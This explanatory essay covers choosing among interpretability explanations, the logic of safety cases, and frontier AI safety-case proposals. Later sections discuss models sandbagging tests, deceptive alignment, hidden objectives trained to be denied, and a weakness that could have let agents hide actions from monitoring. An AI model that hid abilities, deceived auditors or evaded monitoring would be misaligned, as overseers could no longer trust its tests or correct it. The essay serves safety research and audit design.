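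There is no formula for judging whether an explanation uses general laws. A researcher has to judge whether it relies on a law, such as "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure," or on a general statement that could be true only by coincidence, such as "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald."

### How four methods compare

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to rate four interpretability methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and compact proofs of the kind Gross and colleagues wrote. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and represents each group by a typical member.

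Their rubric has three grades, which we can call good, moderate and poor. For simplicity, a method is good if it measures conciseness or complexity, moderate if it uses a weaker measure such as parsimony, and poor if it ignores simplicity. For fruitfulness, a method is good if it tests explanations on new data chosen to make them fail, moderate if the new data are of the same kind as the old, and poor if it uses no new data. Some of the ratings are:

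| Virtue | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuit analysis | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Falsifiable | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Unification | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| General laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

Clustering can roughly predict what a network will do but does not show how the network does it. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders mainly on accuracy and simplicity, but some latents have so little effect on the network's output that an explanation could assign them almost any value. Circuit researchers usually study one circuit at a time and do not give extra credit to explanations of two tasks that share components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs the most promising, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity and generally need a causal mechanism to produce a useful result.

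A good grade means the method takes account of a virtue, not that every explanation it produces has that virtue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the rubric makes the ratings reproducible, but it relies on phrases such as "moderate emphasis", which people may apply differently. The ratings also treat two kinds of sparse autoencoder as one method. Under the rubric, autoencoders judged by the number of active latents should be rated moderate for simplicity, and those judged by description length should be rated good.

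### When majority preference runs in a circle

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the virtues of an explanation can conflict. They suggest looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, where an explanation cannot improve on one virtue without getting worse on another. This excludes any explanation that is worse than another on every virtue. They leave researchers to choose among the rest by weighing the virtues according to their goals.

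A simple idea is to prefer whichever explanation does better on most criteria. Suppose A is a detailed circuit, B is a short algorithm and C is a general principle, and they rank as follows:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose explanation A beats explanation B on accuracy and scope, B beats explanation C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Then whichever explanation we choose, another one is better on two of the three criteria.

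Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He uses a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, treating the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. A rule takes the ranking by each criterion and produces one overall ranking. Okasha thinks a reasonable rule should meet Arrow's four conditions:

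- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory beats another on every criterion, it also ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always decides the overall order, whatever the others favour.

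Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more candidates. Majority voting fails because it does not always produce a ranking. A points system always does, but it breaks the independence condition. If we give 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A, B and C each score 3. If we then find that C should have been last for simplicity, A moves up to second place there and scores 4, while B still scores 3. A now beats B, although their order relative to each other has not changed on any criterion.

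This conclusion is more serious than Kuhn's. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria, but if Okasha is right and the criteria give only rankings, there are no acceptable ways.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, where majority voting can meet all the conditions. But a third theory may appear later, as it did when Wu and colleagues proposed a new explanation in the dispute over group multiplication.

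### Ways out and what they cost

Okasha's preferred solution, which he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings contain. Scores also measure how much better one theory is than another, but they solve the problem only if we can compare them across criteria to some extent.

Suppose explanation A has an accuracy of 0.9 and covers 10 tasks, while B has an accuracy of 0.6 and covers 20. If we add the numbers, B wins by 20.6 to 10.9. If we count the tasks in hundreds, A wins by 1.0 to 0.8. If we multiply the original numbers instead, B wins by 12 to 9, and changing the units does not affect the order. Multiplying requires only that we can compare percentage changes, such as a 10% loss of scope with a 15% gain in accuracy. Okasha notes that this is enough to escape Arrow's result, as long as no score is negative.

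However, it leaves many acceptable rules. For example, squaring the accuracy before multiplying also meets the conditions, and A then wins by 8.1 to 7.2. Okasha says that escaping Arrow's problem, that no rule is acceptable, may lead back to Kuhn's, that no single rule is the right one.

We then need a separate argument for a particular formula. Bayesians have arguments for multiplying the prior probability by the likelihood, and statisticians have arguments for the Akaike score, which is the log-likelihood minus the number of adjustable parameters. The "hard to vary" score has the same form as the Akaike score, so anyone who uses it to rank explanations also has to explain why one bit of complexity should cancel one bit of accuracy.

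Some criteria may not provide scores. Okasha doubts that anyone can measure how much more fruitful one theory is than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula would provide a number only after someone decides how the explanation assigns probabilities.

Another option, suggested in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, is to give every criterion the same set of grades. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not add up the grades in their rubric for interpretability methods, but we could. With 2 points for good, 1 for moderate and 0 for poor, compact proofs score 5 on the four virtues in the table above, circuit analysis 4, sparse autoencoders 3 and clustering 2. The drawback is that we have to assume a moderate grade for general laws is worth as much as a moderate grade for causal mechanism.

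The philosopher Michael Morreau instead rejected the condition of unrestricted domain. He argued that if one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule does not need to handle cases where the order is reversed. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts most of this argument but points out that the impossibility may remain even with fewer cases. He reports a partial answer for two criteria, one of which has a fixed ranking. If neither ranking contains ties, an acceptable rule exists, but for any three theories, one criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair.

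Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific rationality by degrees*, object that Okasha treats rationality as all or nothing, when a rule that nearly always works may be rational enough. Without ties, three criteria can rank three explanations in 216 ways, and majority voting produces a cycle, in which each explanation loses to another, in only 12 of them. In related work, they argue that ambiguity in the criteria can help, because a scientist whose rankings produce a cycle can reconsider how she interpreted one of the criteria. With three criteria and three theories, swapping two neighbouring theories in one ranking can always break the cycle. With five theories, majority voting works in 88% of cases, either immediately or after one such swap.

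The drawback is that the scientist may decide the winner by choosing which criterion to reinterpret. In the circular example above, A wins if she swaps A and C in the simplicity ranking, B wins if she swaps A and B in the accuracy ranking, and C wins if she swaps B and C in the accuracy ranking. She would need a reason for the swap other than wanting to break the circle.

Under Bradley's weaker standard, a rational choice has to rule out some theories but does not have to rank them all. This fits how many interpretability tests work. But in the circular example, no explanation is worse than another on every criterion, so comparing the rankings alone would not rule any of them out.

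### A fixed order of priority

We can also put the criteria in order and use each one only to break ties left by those before it, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then their second. This always gives a ranking once people have agreed on the order, and it violates only the condition against dictatorship. But choosing the order is a judgement, and it can change the result. In the example, A wins if accuracy comes first, B if simplicity does, and C if scope does.

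Okasha considers putting accuracy first, as a strict empiricist might, and sees two problems. It is unclear whether simplicity or scope should come second, and because data usually contain errors, a theory that fits the data too closely may fit the errors as well. Putting accuracy first causes a further problem in interpretability. The complete record of a network's arithmetic is perfectly accurate, so a simpler explanation could rank above it only if it were perfectly accurate too.

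Exact ties are also rare, so the second criterion would hardly ever matter. We could treat small differences as ties, but then the ranking may become circular again. Suppose three explanations have accuracies of 90.0%, 90.8% and 91.6%, each is simpler than the next, and we ignore accuracy differences of less than one percentage point. On simplicity, the first beats the second and the second beats the third. But the third beats the first on accuracy, because they differ by 1.6 points.

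A pass mark avoids this. If we require an accuracy of at least 90% and then choose the simplest explanation that passes, we choose the first one, because the complete record also passes but is less simple. The result now depends on the pass mark, since only the third explanation would pass at 91%.

It makes sense to apply a pass-or-fail test first when nothing else could make up for failing it. For example, brevity does not make a self-contradictory explanation acceptable. The validity filter treats each of its four conditions as a test of this kind. The case for putting a test first is less clear for criteria such as faithfulness, where a small shortfall may not matter.

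The choice between Wang and colleagues' two circuits can depend on the pass mark for faithfulness. The simpler circuit was more faithful, but the 26-head circuit did better on most of the completeness tests. Suppose we test faithfulness first and then choose the more complete of the circuits that pass. If we allow a gap of 0.5 from the full model's logit difference, both pass and we choose the 26-head circuit, but if we allow only 0.2, the simpler circuit is the only one that passes. Someone who wants a small set of heads that reproduces the model's average score may prefer the stricter limit, while someone who wants to know what the model will do when parts of it fail needs the backup heads and has good reason to allow the larger gap.

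## Defects that rule out a safety case

Some defects rule out a safety case whatever its other strengths. For example, if the conclusion does not follow from the premises, more evidence for the premises will not help. A reviewer can sometimes find such a defect without special knowledge of the system or an estimate of how dangerous it is.

### Validity, support and scope

A reviewer can ask three separate questions about a safety case:

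1. Is the argument valid? In a valid argument, the conclusion has to be true if all the premises are true.
2. Are the premises supported? Each one needs good evidence.
3. Does the scope match the real use? The case has to cover the system that people will actually use, in the setting where they will use it.

A case can pass two of these tests and fail the other. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer may let people use a model only through an online interface or publish its parameters. A safety case for the online version could be valid and well supported but would not cover the published parameters, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards or train the model further.

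### A missing premise

The pathogen safety case has a gap, which is easier to see in a shorter version:

- Premise 1: a model that cannot do any of the difficult steps gives a beginner no serious help.
- Premise 2: this model scored below the limit on the test of every step.
- Conclusion: this model gives a beginner no serious help.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. A model could be able to do every step but recognise the tests and answer them badly. It would score below the limit, so premise 2 would be true. Premise 1 would also be true, because it concerns only models that cannot do the steps, but the conclusion would be false. One such possibility, however unlikely, shows that the argument is invalid.

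The argument needs a third premise, that the tests drew out the model's full ability, meaning that if the model could do any of the steps, it would have scored above the limit on the test of that step. Given that premise, the model cannot do any of the steps, because it scored below the limit on every test, and the conclusion follows from premise 1.

A reviewer can find this gap without judging how likely harm is. Someone who expects AI to cause an epidemic and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can both see that the original argument is invalid, even if both believe the missing premise. The rule that a safety case must be valid therefore gives a definite answer here, much like Laudan's rule about contradictions.

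However, the developer can make the argument valid by adding one premise. Reviewers then have to ask whether that premise is supported. Evidence for it might be that skilled testers had plenty of time, or that training the model on the steps did not raise its scores. If reviewers disagree, they will know that they disagree about how much of this evidence is enough.

Checking validity also includes checking that each term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. If "serious help" means complete instructions in premise 1 but any useful advice in the conclusion, the argument looks valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

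### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules for assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. Steps in these cases are often inductive, meaning the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, or valid in the sense above, wherever possible.

One of their examples is the claim that a system's testing was sound. Three smaller claims support it: the testers had a sound way of judging whether each result was correct, they followed a sound procedure, and they tested the software that people will actually use. Even if all three are true, the testing could still be unsound for some other reason. The inference therefore needs a side-condition, an extra premise that nothing else threatens the soundness of the testing, and this premise needs its own evidence, such as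 a systematic study of how testing goes wrong.

Developers often cannot supply such evidence early in a project. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-condition that amounts to "something missing here" and leaving it unsupported, so everyone can see the gap. If a gap remains at the end, the developer has to acknowledge it and give it special attention.

Evidence has to meet a further requirement. It must be more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a popular measure of this, where e is the evidence, c is the claim and ¬c is its opposite:

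weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

For an invented example, let c be the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and let e be a low test score. Suppose a model without the ability gets a low score 95% of the time. If a model with the ability gets one only 5% of the time, the weight is 0.90/1.00, or 0.9, and the low score is strong evidence for c. If models with the ability often recognise the test and get a low score 85% of the time, the weight is 0.10/1.80, or about 0.06, and the same score is almost worthless as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend calculating such figures, but they think that asking the question informally already helps.

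A claim can be too vague to support a safety case. "The system passed 1,000 tests" doesn't establish reliability, because almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts the failures in between. Bloomfield and Rushby would replace it with a claim that the system passed a given number of tests in a row and had no other failures.

Developers and reviewers have to search for two kinds of defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a tester getting the model to guide a beginner through the steps. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not justify the claim, even though the claim may still be true. For example, if the testers had no training in biology, their failure to get this guidance is weak evidence that the model can't give it.

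According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies these ideas to AI, the team should look for evidence for and against every defeater. If a defeater turns out to be correct, they have to change the argument or the system. The case is incomplete and does not support its main claim until they have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

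The final requirement is indefeasibility. A safety case is indefeasible if it addresses every doubt that anyone has identified, no remaining credible doubt would change its conclusion, and no new information we could reasonably expect should overturn it. Some doubts may remain, as long as people have examined them and made a deliberate decision about them.

### What a machine or a stranger could check

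A program can check for some of these defects. If someone writes the argument in a formal language, a program can confirm that each deductive step is valid. It can also list claims with no evidence and defeaters with no response. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes analysing Assurance 2.0 cases with an automated reasoning program. But the program relies on the translator's interpretation of each claim, and it cannot check whether a test took place.

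A careful reader who knows nothing about pathogens can still notice that a premise has nothing to do with the conclusion, or that the tests used an earlier version of the model. But they probably could not judge a side-condition such as "these are the only three ways in which the testing could be unsound", because that requires knowledge of the subject.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts that nobody knows about. Such doubts are always possible, so this would rule out every safety case if taken literally. They therefore count only credible doubts, and ask for a search thorough enough to persuade the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the decision. "Credible" is the hardest word to apply. For example, a developer and an outside reviewer may disagree about whether it is credible that a particular model hides its abilities. The framework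 requires them to record the doubt and answer it, but does not settle which of them is right.

Indefeasibility is therefore only partly a matter of judgment. Once everyone agrees that a doubt is credible and would change the conclusion, the case fails until someone resolves the doubt. Deciding which doubts are credible does take judgment, something like what Duhem called good sense.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

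In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. Two were preliminary and concerned European air traffic. One of these was for allowing aircraft to fly closer together vertically, and the other was for managing the airspace of many countries as a whole. The third case was for a radioactive waste store, in a layer of Swiss clay, that had to remain safe for at least ten million years.

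Two reviewers read each case separately, marked reasoning that they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list:

| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The vertical distance case included four reasons to believe there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one was relevant. The other three were that parts of the training had been specified, which does not show that the training is good.

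In the whole-airspace case, the argument was that the airspace would be safe because each region would be. Both reviewers objected that this left out what happens between regions, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. This is the same kind of gap as a missing side-condition, and the reviewers could find it without knowing how likely a collision was.

The waste case claimed a cautious treatment of uncertainties but gave no evidence of it. Reviewer A also objected to an argument that relied on nobody having found a serious problem, but the reviewers later agreed that this reasoning was sound. Greenwell and colleagues call it a fallacy to treat a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it, unless somebody has searched thoroughly enough for counter-evidence. AISI sets a similar condition for trusting a red team, and both conditions require reviewers to judge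 whether the search was good enough.

The table gives only a rough idea of how common fallacies are. The reviewers could have missed some, and they chose cases that people without expert knowledge could follow. They also marked mostly different passages. In the vertical distance case, the figures imply that both reviewers marked only four of the 29 passages. This is partly because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring error, while reviewer B marked it every time. But each also found two examples of misleading language, with none in common. Greenwell and colleagues judged the arguments, not the safety of the systems, so their results do not show that any of the three systems was dangerous.

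They combined their findings with five general lists of fallacies to make a list of 33, in eight categories. One category is circular reasoning, in which an argument uses its conclusion as a premise or defines a key term so that the conclusion is trivially true. Another is leaving out key evidence, which includes the mistake about regions.

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) sort defeaters from real cases into seven categories because they think the search for defeaters still lacks structure. Reviewers can use such lists to remember what to look for, but they still have to recognise each defect. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note that people review safety arguments by hand, which takes expensive expertise. They propose automating part of the work.

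### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The safety case had the expected form, including a list of hazards and an assessment of them. But the people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork documenting what they already believed.

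Assuming that the Nimrod was safe made its safety case circular, because the purpose of the case was to find out whether the aircraft was safe. Circular arguments can pass a test of validity. "The Nimrod is safe, therefore the Nimrod is safe" is valid, since the conclusion has to be true if the premise is. The argument is defective because its premise has no support independent of the conclusion.

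The flying record was some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about this danger. Such a fire required a rare combination of a fuel leak and a hot surface, so decades without one were likely even if the danger existed.

The circular reasoning would also have been hard to find by reading the argument alone. Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking off their list because nobody is likely to put it explicitly in a safety case. In the Nimrod case, the belief that the aircraft was safe affected how carefully people looked for hazards and how seriously they took them. But some of the results were visible. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left many hazards "open" or "unclassified" when it handed over its work. A reviewer applying the rule that every defeater must be resolved could have rejected the case because of those hazards, without any technical knowledge of fuel pipes.

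### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do when they search for hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, since people writing a safety case are trying to support the system. They consider outside reviewers a good defence, but note that they usually review the work only at intervals, mostly towards the end. Several of their rules are meant to guard against the bias throughout the project. Writers have to ask whether their evidence would look the same if the claim were false, and record the defeaters they considered.

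They also suggest having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed, whereas the safety case has to answer all of them. However, a completely independent team may raise objections unrelated to the original argument.

Countercases are a reasonable answer to the claim that safety cases must be one-sided, because building one means trying to show that the system is unsafe. They are a less convincing answer to the practical problem of people treating safety cases as paperwork, since those people can treat a list of defeaters the same way. The Nimrod's independent adviser did not prevent the failure either. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers to use their ideas, but they had not yet evaluated countercases in practice.

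### Proposals for frontier AI

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described four types of argument that an AI developer might use. Each type tends to depend on a premise that is easy to leave out:

| Type of argument | What it claims | What it also has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system cannot cause a catastrophe | The tests drew out its full ability |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it from causing one | The safeguards work against this system |
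| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but will not | It behaves in use as it does in tests |
| Deference | Trusted AI advisers judge it to be safe | The advisers are themselves reliable |

Buhl and colleagues, who proposed a four-part structure for safety cases the same year, think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. They count design, training and adding safeguards as development. The wider scope matters because a system might cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

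In 2025 Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. Under this approach, developers should consider safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy, treat the social and technical sides together, and follow established practice in safety engineering. The argument also covers the whole system and the context in which people use it, so a case based only on tests of the model would be incomplete, even if the tests were excellent. It is much harder to judge whether a case is suitably balanced than to spot this omission.

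Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 critique of safety cases for frontier AI, with Feakins and others. Besides the worry about paper safety, they raise several more specific objections. One concerns a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The template claims that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and attaches evidence directly to that claim, with no argument to explain how the evidence supports it. "No risk" is a very strong claim and tests cover only some attacks, so an outside reader could find this kind of gap.

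Feakins and colleagues also object to the scope of Clymer and colleagues' approach, which focuses on a particular period of deployment. They want a safety case to follow a system from its design until people stop using it. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a fault, such as a system having learned the wrong goal, becomes a hazard only once it could do harm on this scale, and who decides. Reviewers who answer differently will reject different safety cases, even if they agree on the facts.

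Clymer and colleagues also suggested turning some safety arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist to let developers make arguments suited to their own systems. This flexibility is an advantage, but it makes it harder to say in advance what would fail. A regulator could keep most of this flexibility by fixing only some grounds for rejection, such as an unanswered defeater, and letting developers choose how to argue.

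The disagreement over "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, is harder to assess. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But a risk case is much like Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, which also comes from safety engineering. The Ministry's rejection is not in itself a reason to think risk cases would fail for AI.

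Feakins and colleagues give their own example, whose top-level claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They support this claim by showing how a developer could control two dangers: the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. By the standards of Assurance 2.0, the argument also needs a side-condition that nothing else could cause a catastrophe. They chose the two dangers only as examples, but a developer who copied the structure would have to supply that side-condition, which would be very hard to support.

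### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In its September 2026 statement, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company. A safety case that followed them would therefore not justify releasing a model.

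The documents have to cover three kinds of protection. The developer should train the model not to misbehave, contain it so that it cannot reach other systems, and monitor what it does. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account, describes how the review should work:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
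- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the training.
- Auditors get enough access to check that the case is sound.
- If a new problem could undermine the case, such as a security flaw, the company has a plan ready to pause all the affected training.

The dissenting report is similar to a countercase, and under the plan to pause, a new defeater is a reason to stop. Both address part of Leveson's objection. The people who run the training also have a personal reason to take the safety case seriously, because OpenAI wants to include it in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

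The guidelines are clearer about who can reject a safety case than about when they must. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, but a veto depends on the judgement of the person who uses it. The Indian Express also reports that developers should track whether models recognise when someone is testing them and should set "blocking thresholds". This is directly relevant to the missing premise in the pathogen example, but the newspaper gives no figure for a threshold. A company that sets its own threshold could choose one that its models already meet.

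OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models that month, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Later in October, Redwood Research and METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This would be an undercutting defeater for any safety case that relied on that monitoring, because a lack of alerts would no longer show that the agents had behaved well. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. An outside reviewer would therefore have had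 to treat the defeater as unresolved or trust the company's statement.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before it moved to public use. Under the ambiguous rule described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the combined protections at each stage must be "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it has access to.

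OpenAI's leaders have since proposed requiring all companies to show adequate safeguards when their models are about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. A shared standard would make it harder for a company to choose a threshold that suits its own models. But the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play, so it does not settle who could reject a safety case that the company itself had accepted.

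## Interpretability findings as evidence in a safety case

The pathogen safety case needs evidence that the model was not hiding its abilities during testing, and test scores alone cannot provide it. A model that hides an ability must differ internally from one that lacks it, so a developer might look for evidence inside the network. How much that evidence supports the safety case depends on what researchers have found.

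### Claims of presence and absence

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent deception, and the developer wants to use it in a monitor. The safety case would include the premise that the monitor raises an alarm when the model tries to deceive someone. To support this premise, the researchers have to show that, under the conditions the safety case covers, the direction is active when the model deceives people and mostly inactive when it does not. If the developer also plans to prevent deception by suppressing the direction, they need to show experimentally that this works.

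A claim of presence is a claim that something exists in a network and does a particular job. Researchers can support such a claim with successful experiments even if they understand little else about the network.

A claim of absence, such as "this model has no mechanism for deception", is much harder to support. It covers every part of the network and every input, so researchers would need an explanation complete enough to rule out a mechanism they had missed. Even for one narrow task in a small model, Wang and colleagues' circuit failed the strictest completeness tests. Larger models are harder to explain completely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the features,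 and nobody could say whether these included the ones that matter for deception.

In principle, someone who understood nearly all of a model could run only the parts they understood, which would leave out any unknown mechanism for deception. But nobody can yet explain enough of a large model for the explained parts to work well on their own.

A developer can also narrow the claim, for example by saying that no known sign of deception appeared in 10,000 test conversations. This narrower claim is much easier to support, but the safety case then needs another premise to connect those conversations with untested ones.

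### Anthropic's sketches

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to sabotage its own safety tests. The evidence in the sketches is imaginary, and Anthropic did not think any of them fully addressed the risk.

The first sketch relies on a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool:

1. Researchers list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret plans, and look for features that match them.
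2. They pick out features of high concern, such as the intention to carry out a harmful plan. These should rarely be active in harmless conversations.
3. The company monitors these features while people use the model. If one becomes active, the session ends. If this happens more than a handful of times, the company withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
4. Researchers check whether the model behaves differently when it believes that nobody is watching. They tell it either that it is in a test or that it is talking to a real person without monitoring, and change features related to truth so that it acts as if it believes them.

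The sketch requires that the company never use the features in training, because this could teach the model to avoid activating them. The features must also pass tests on three model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Some features of concern must be active every time a model organism misbehaves but inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off must prevent the misbehaviour. Finally, a red team that knows the method, but not the specific features, tries to build a misaligned model that escapes detection. The red team must explain how such a model could plausibly arise in training, and the defenders must catch every such model.

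The safety case must also address features the autoencoder may have missed. Researchers estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden behaviour and how many the autoencoder needs to learn the corresponding feature. If planting the behaviour takes 1,000 examples and learning the feature takes 100, the autoencoder must be trained on at least a tenth of the model's training data, and somewhat more to allow for chance. Anthropic warns that the real numbers may make this impractical.

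Anthropic lists other problems. A feature for harmful intentions might be active when the model writes about a fictional villain such as Voldemort. Whether a feature is dangerous may depend on the circuit it belongs to. The model might detect that someone has altered its activations. The standard for passing the red-team test is also unclear if the red team wins one round and the defenders then improve their methods and win the rest.

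The second sketch relies on test scenarios that the model cannot tell apart from real use. Researchers check this by training a probe to distinguish the two from the model's activations. Here the developer wants the probe to do badly. A trained probe may pick up accidental differences that the model could never use, but asking the model to tell the scenarios apart may understate what it can do. Anthropic finds it hard to justify any particular test that falls between these two methods.

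Anthropic has since tried writing a safety case for a real model, Claude Opus 4. It called this a pilot exercise and knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report covers nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Writing it revealed practical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

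Researchers at Anthropic have also altered a real model's activations to study whether it recognises tests, much as in the fourth step of the first sketch. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple changes to Claude Sonnet's activations worked better than complex methods.

### How much to expect from interpretability

Amodei argues for interpretability because behavioural tests are weak. A model that deceives people may also deceive its testers, so he compares questioning it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He thinks researchers can get round this by looking inside the model. As evidence of progress, he describes how researchers traced a model's steps in naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which helps to activate "Austin". Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to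 10 years, but his main worry is that very powerful AI may arrive first. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, does not expect interpretability to detect deception reliably in systems far more capable than people. Current tools miss features and introduce errors, and researchers usually have no known answer to check the results against. Networks also seem to contain many small, messy mechanisms, any of which might matter. A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. For these reasons, researchers who find no deception may have missed it.

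Nanda thinks that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, have equally serious problems. He therefore wants to combine several methods that fail in different ways. His team no longer aims for a complete understanding of models, and checks its methods on practical tasks instead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

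Amodei's and Nanda's views are closer than they appear. A tool could detect most problems, as Amodei hopes, and still not justify the claim that a particular model has none. Nanda's argument counts strongly against a safety case that depends on interpretability alone, but only weakly against using interpretability alongside other evidence.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden problems by planting one in a model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to hide this. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. Amodei says that some of the successful teams in Anthropic's exercise used interpretability tools well.

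Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but all four examined the same model. In another exercise, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and the pathogen safety case has to rule out such behavior.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and has been trained to deny it. An AI agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

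| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
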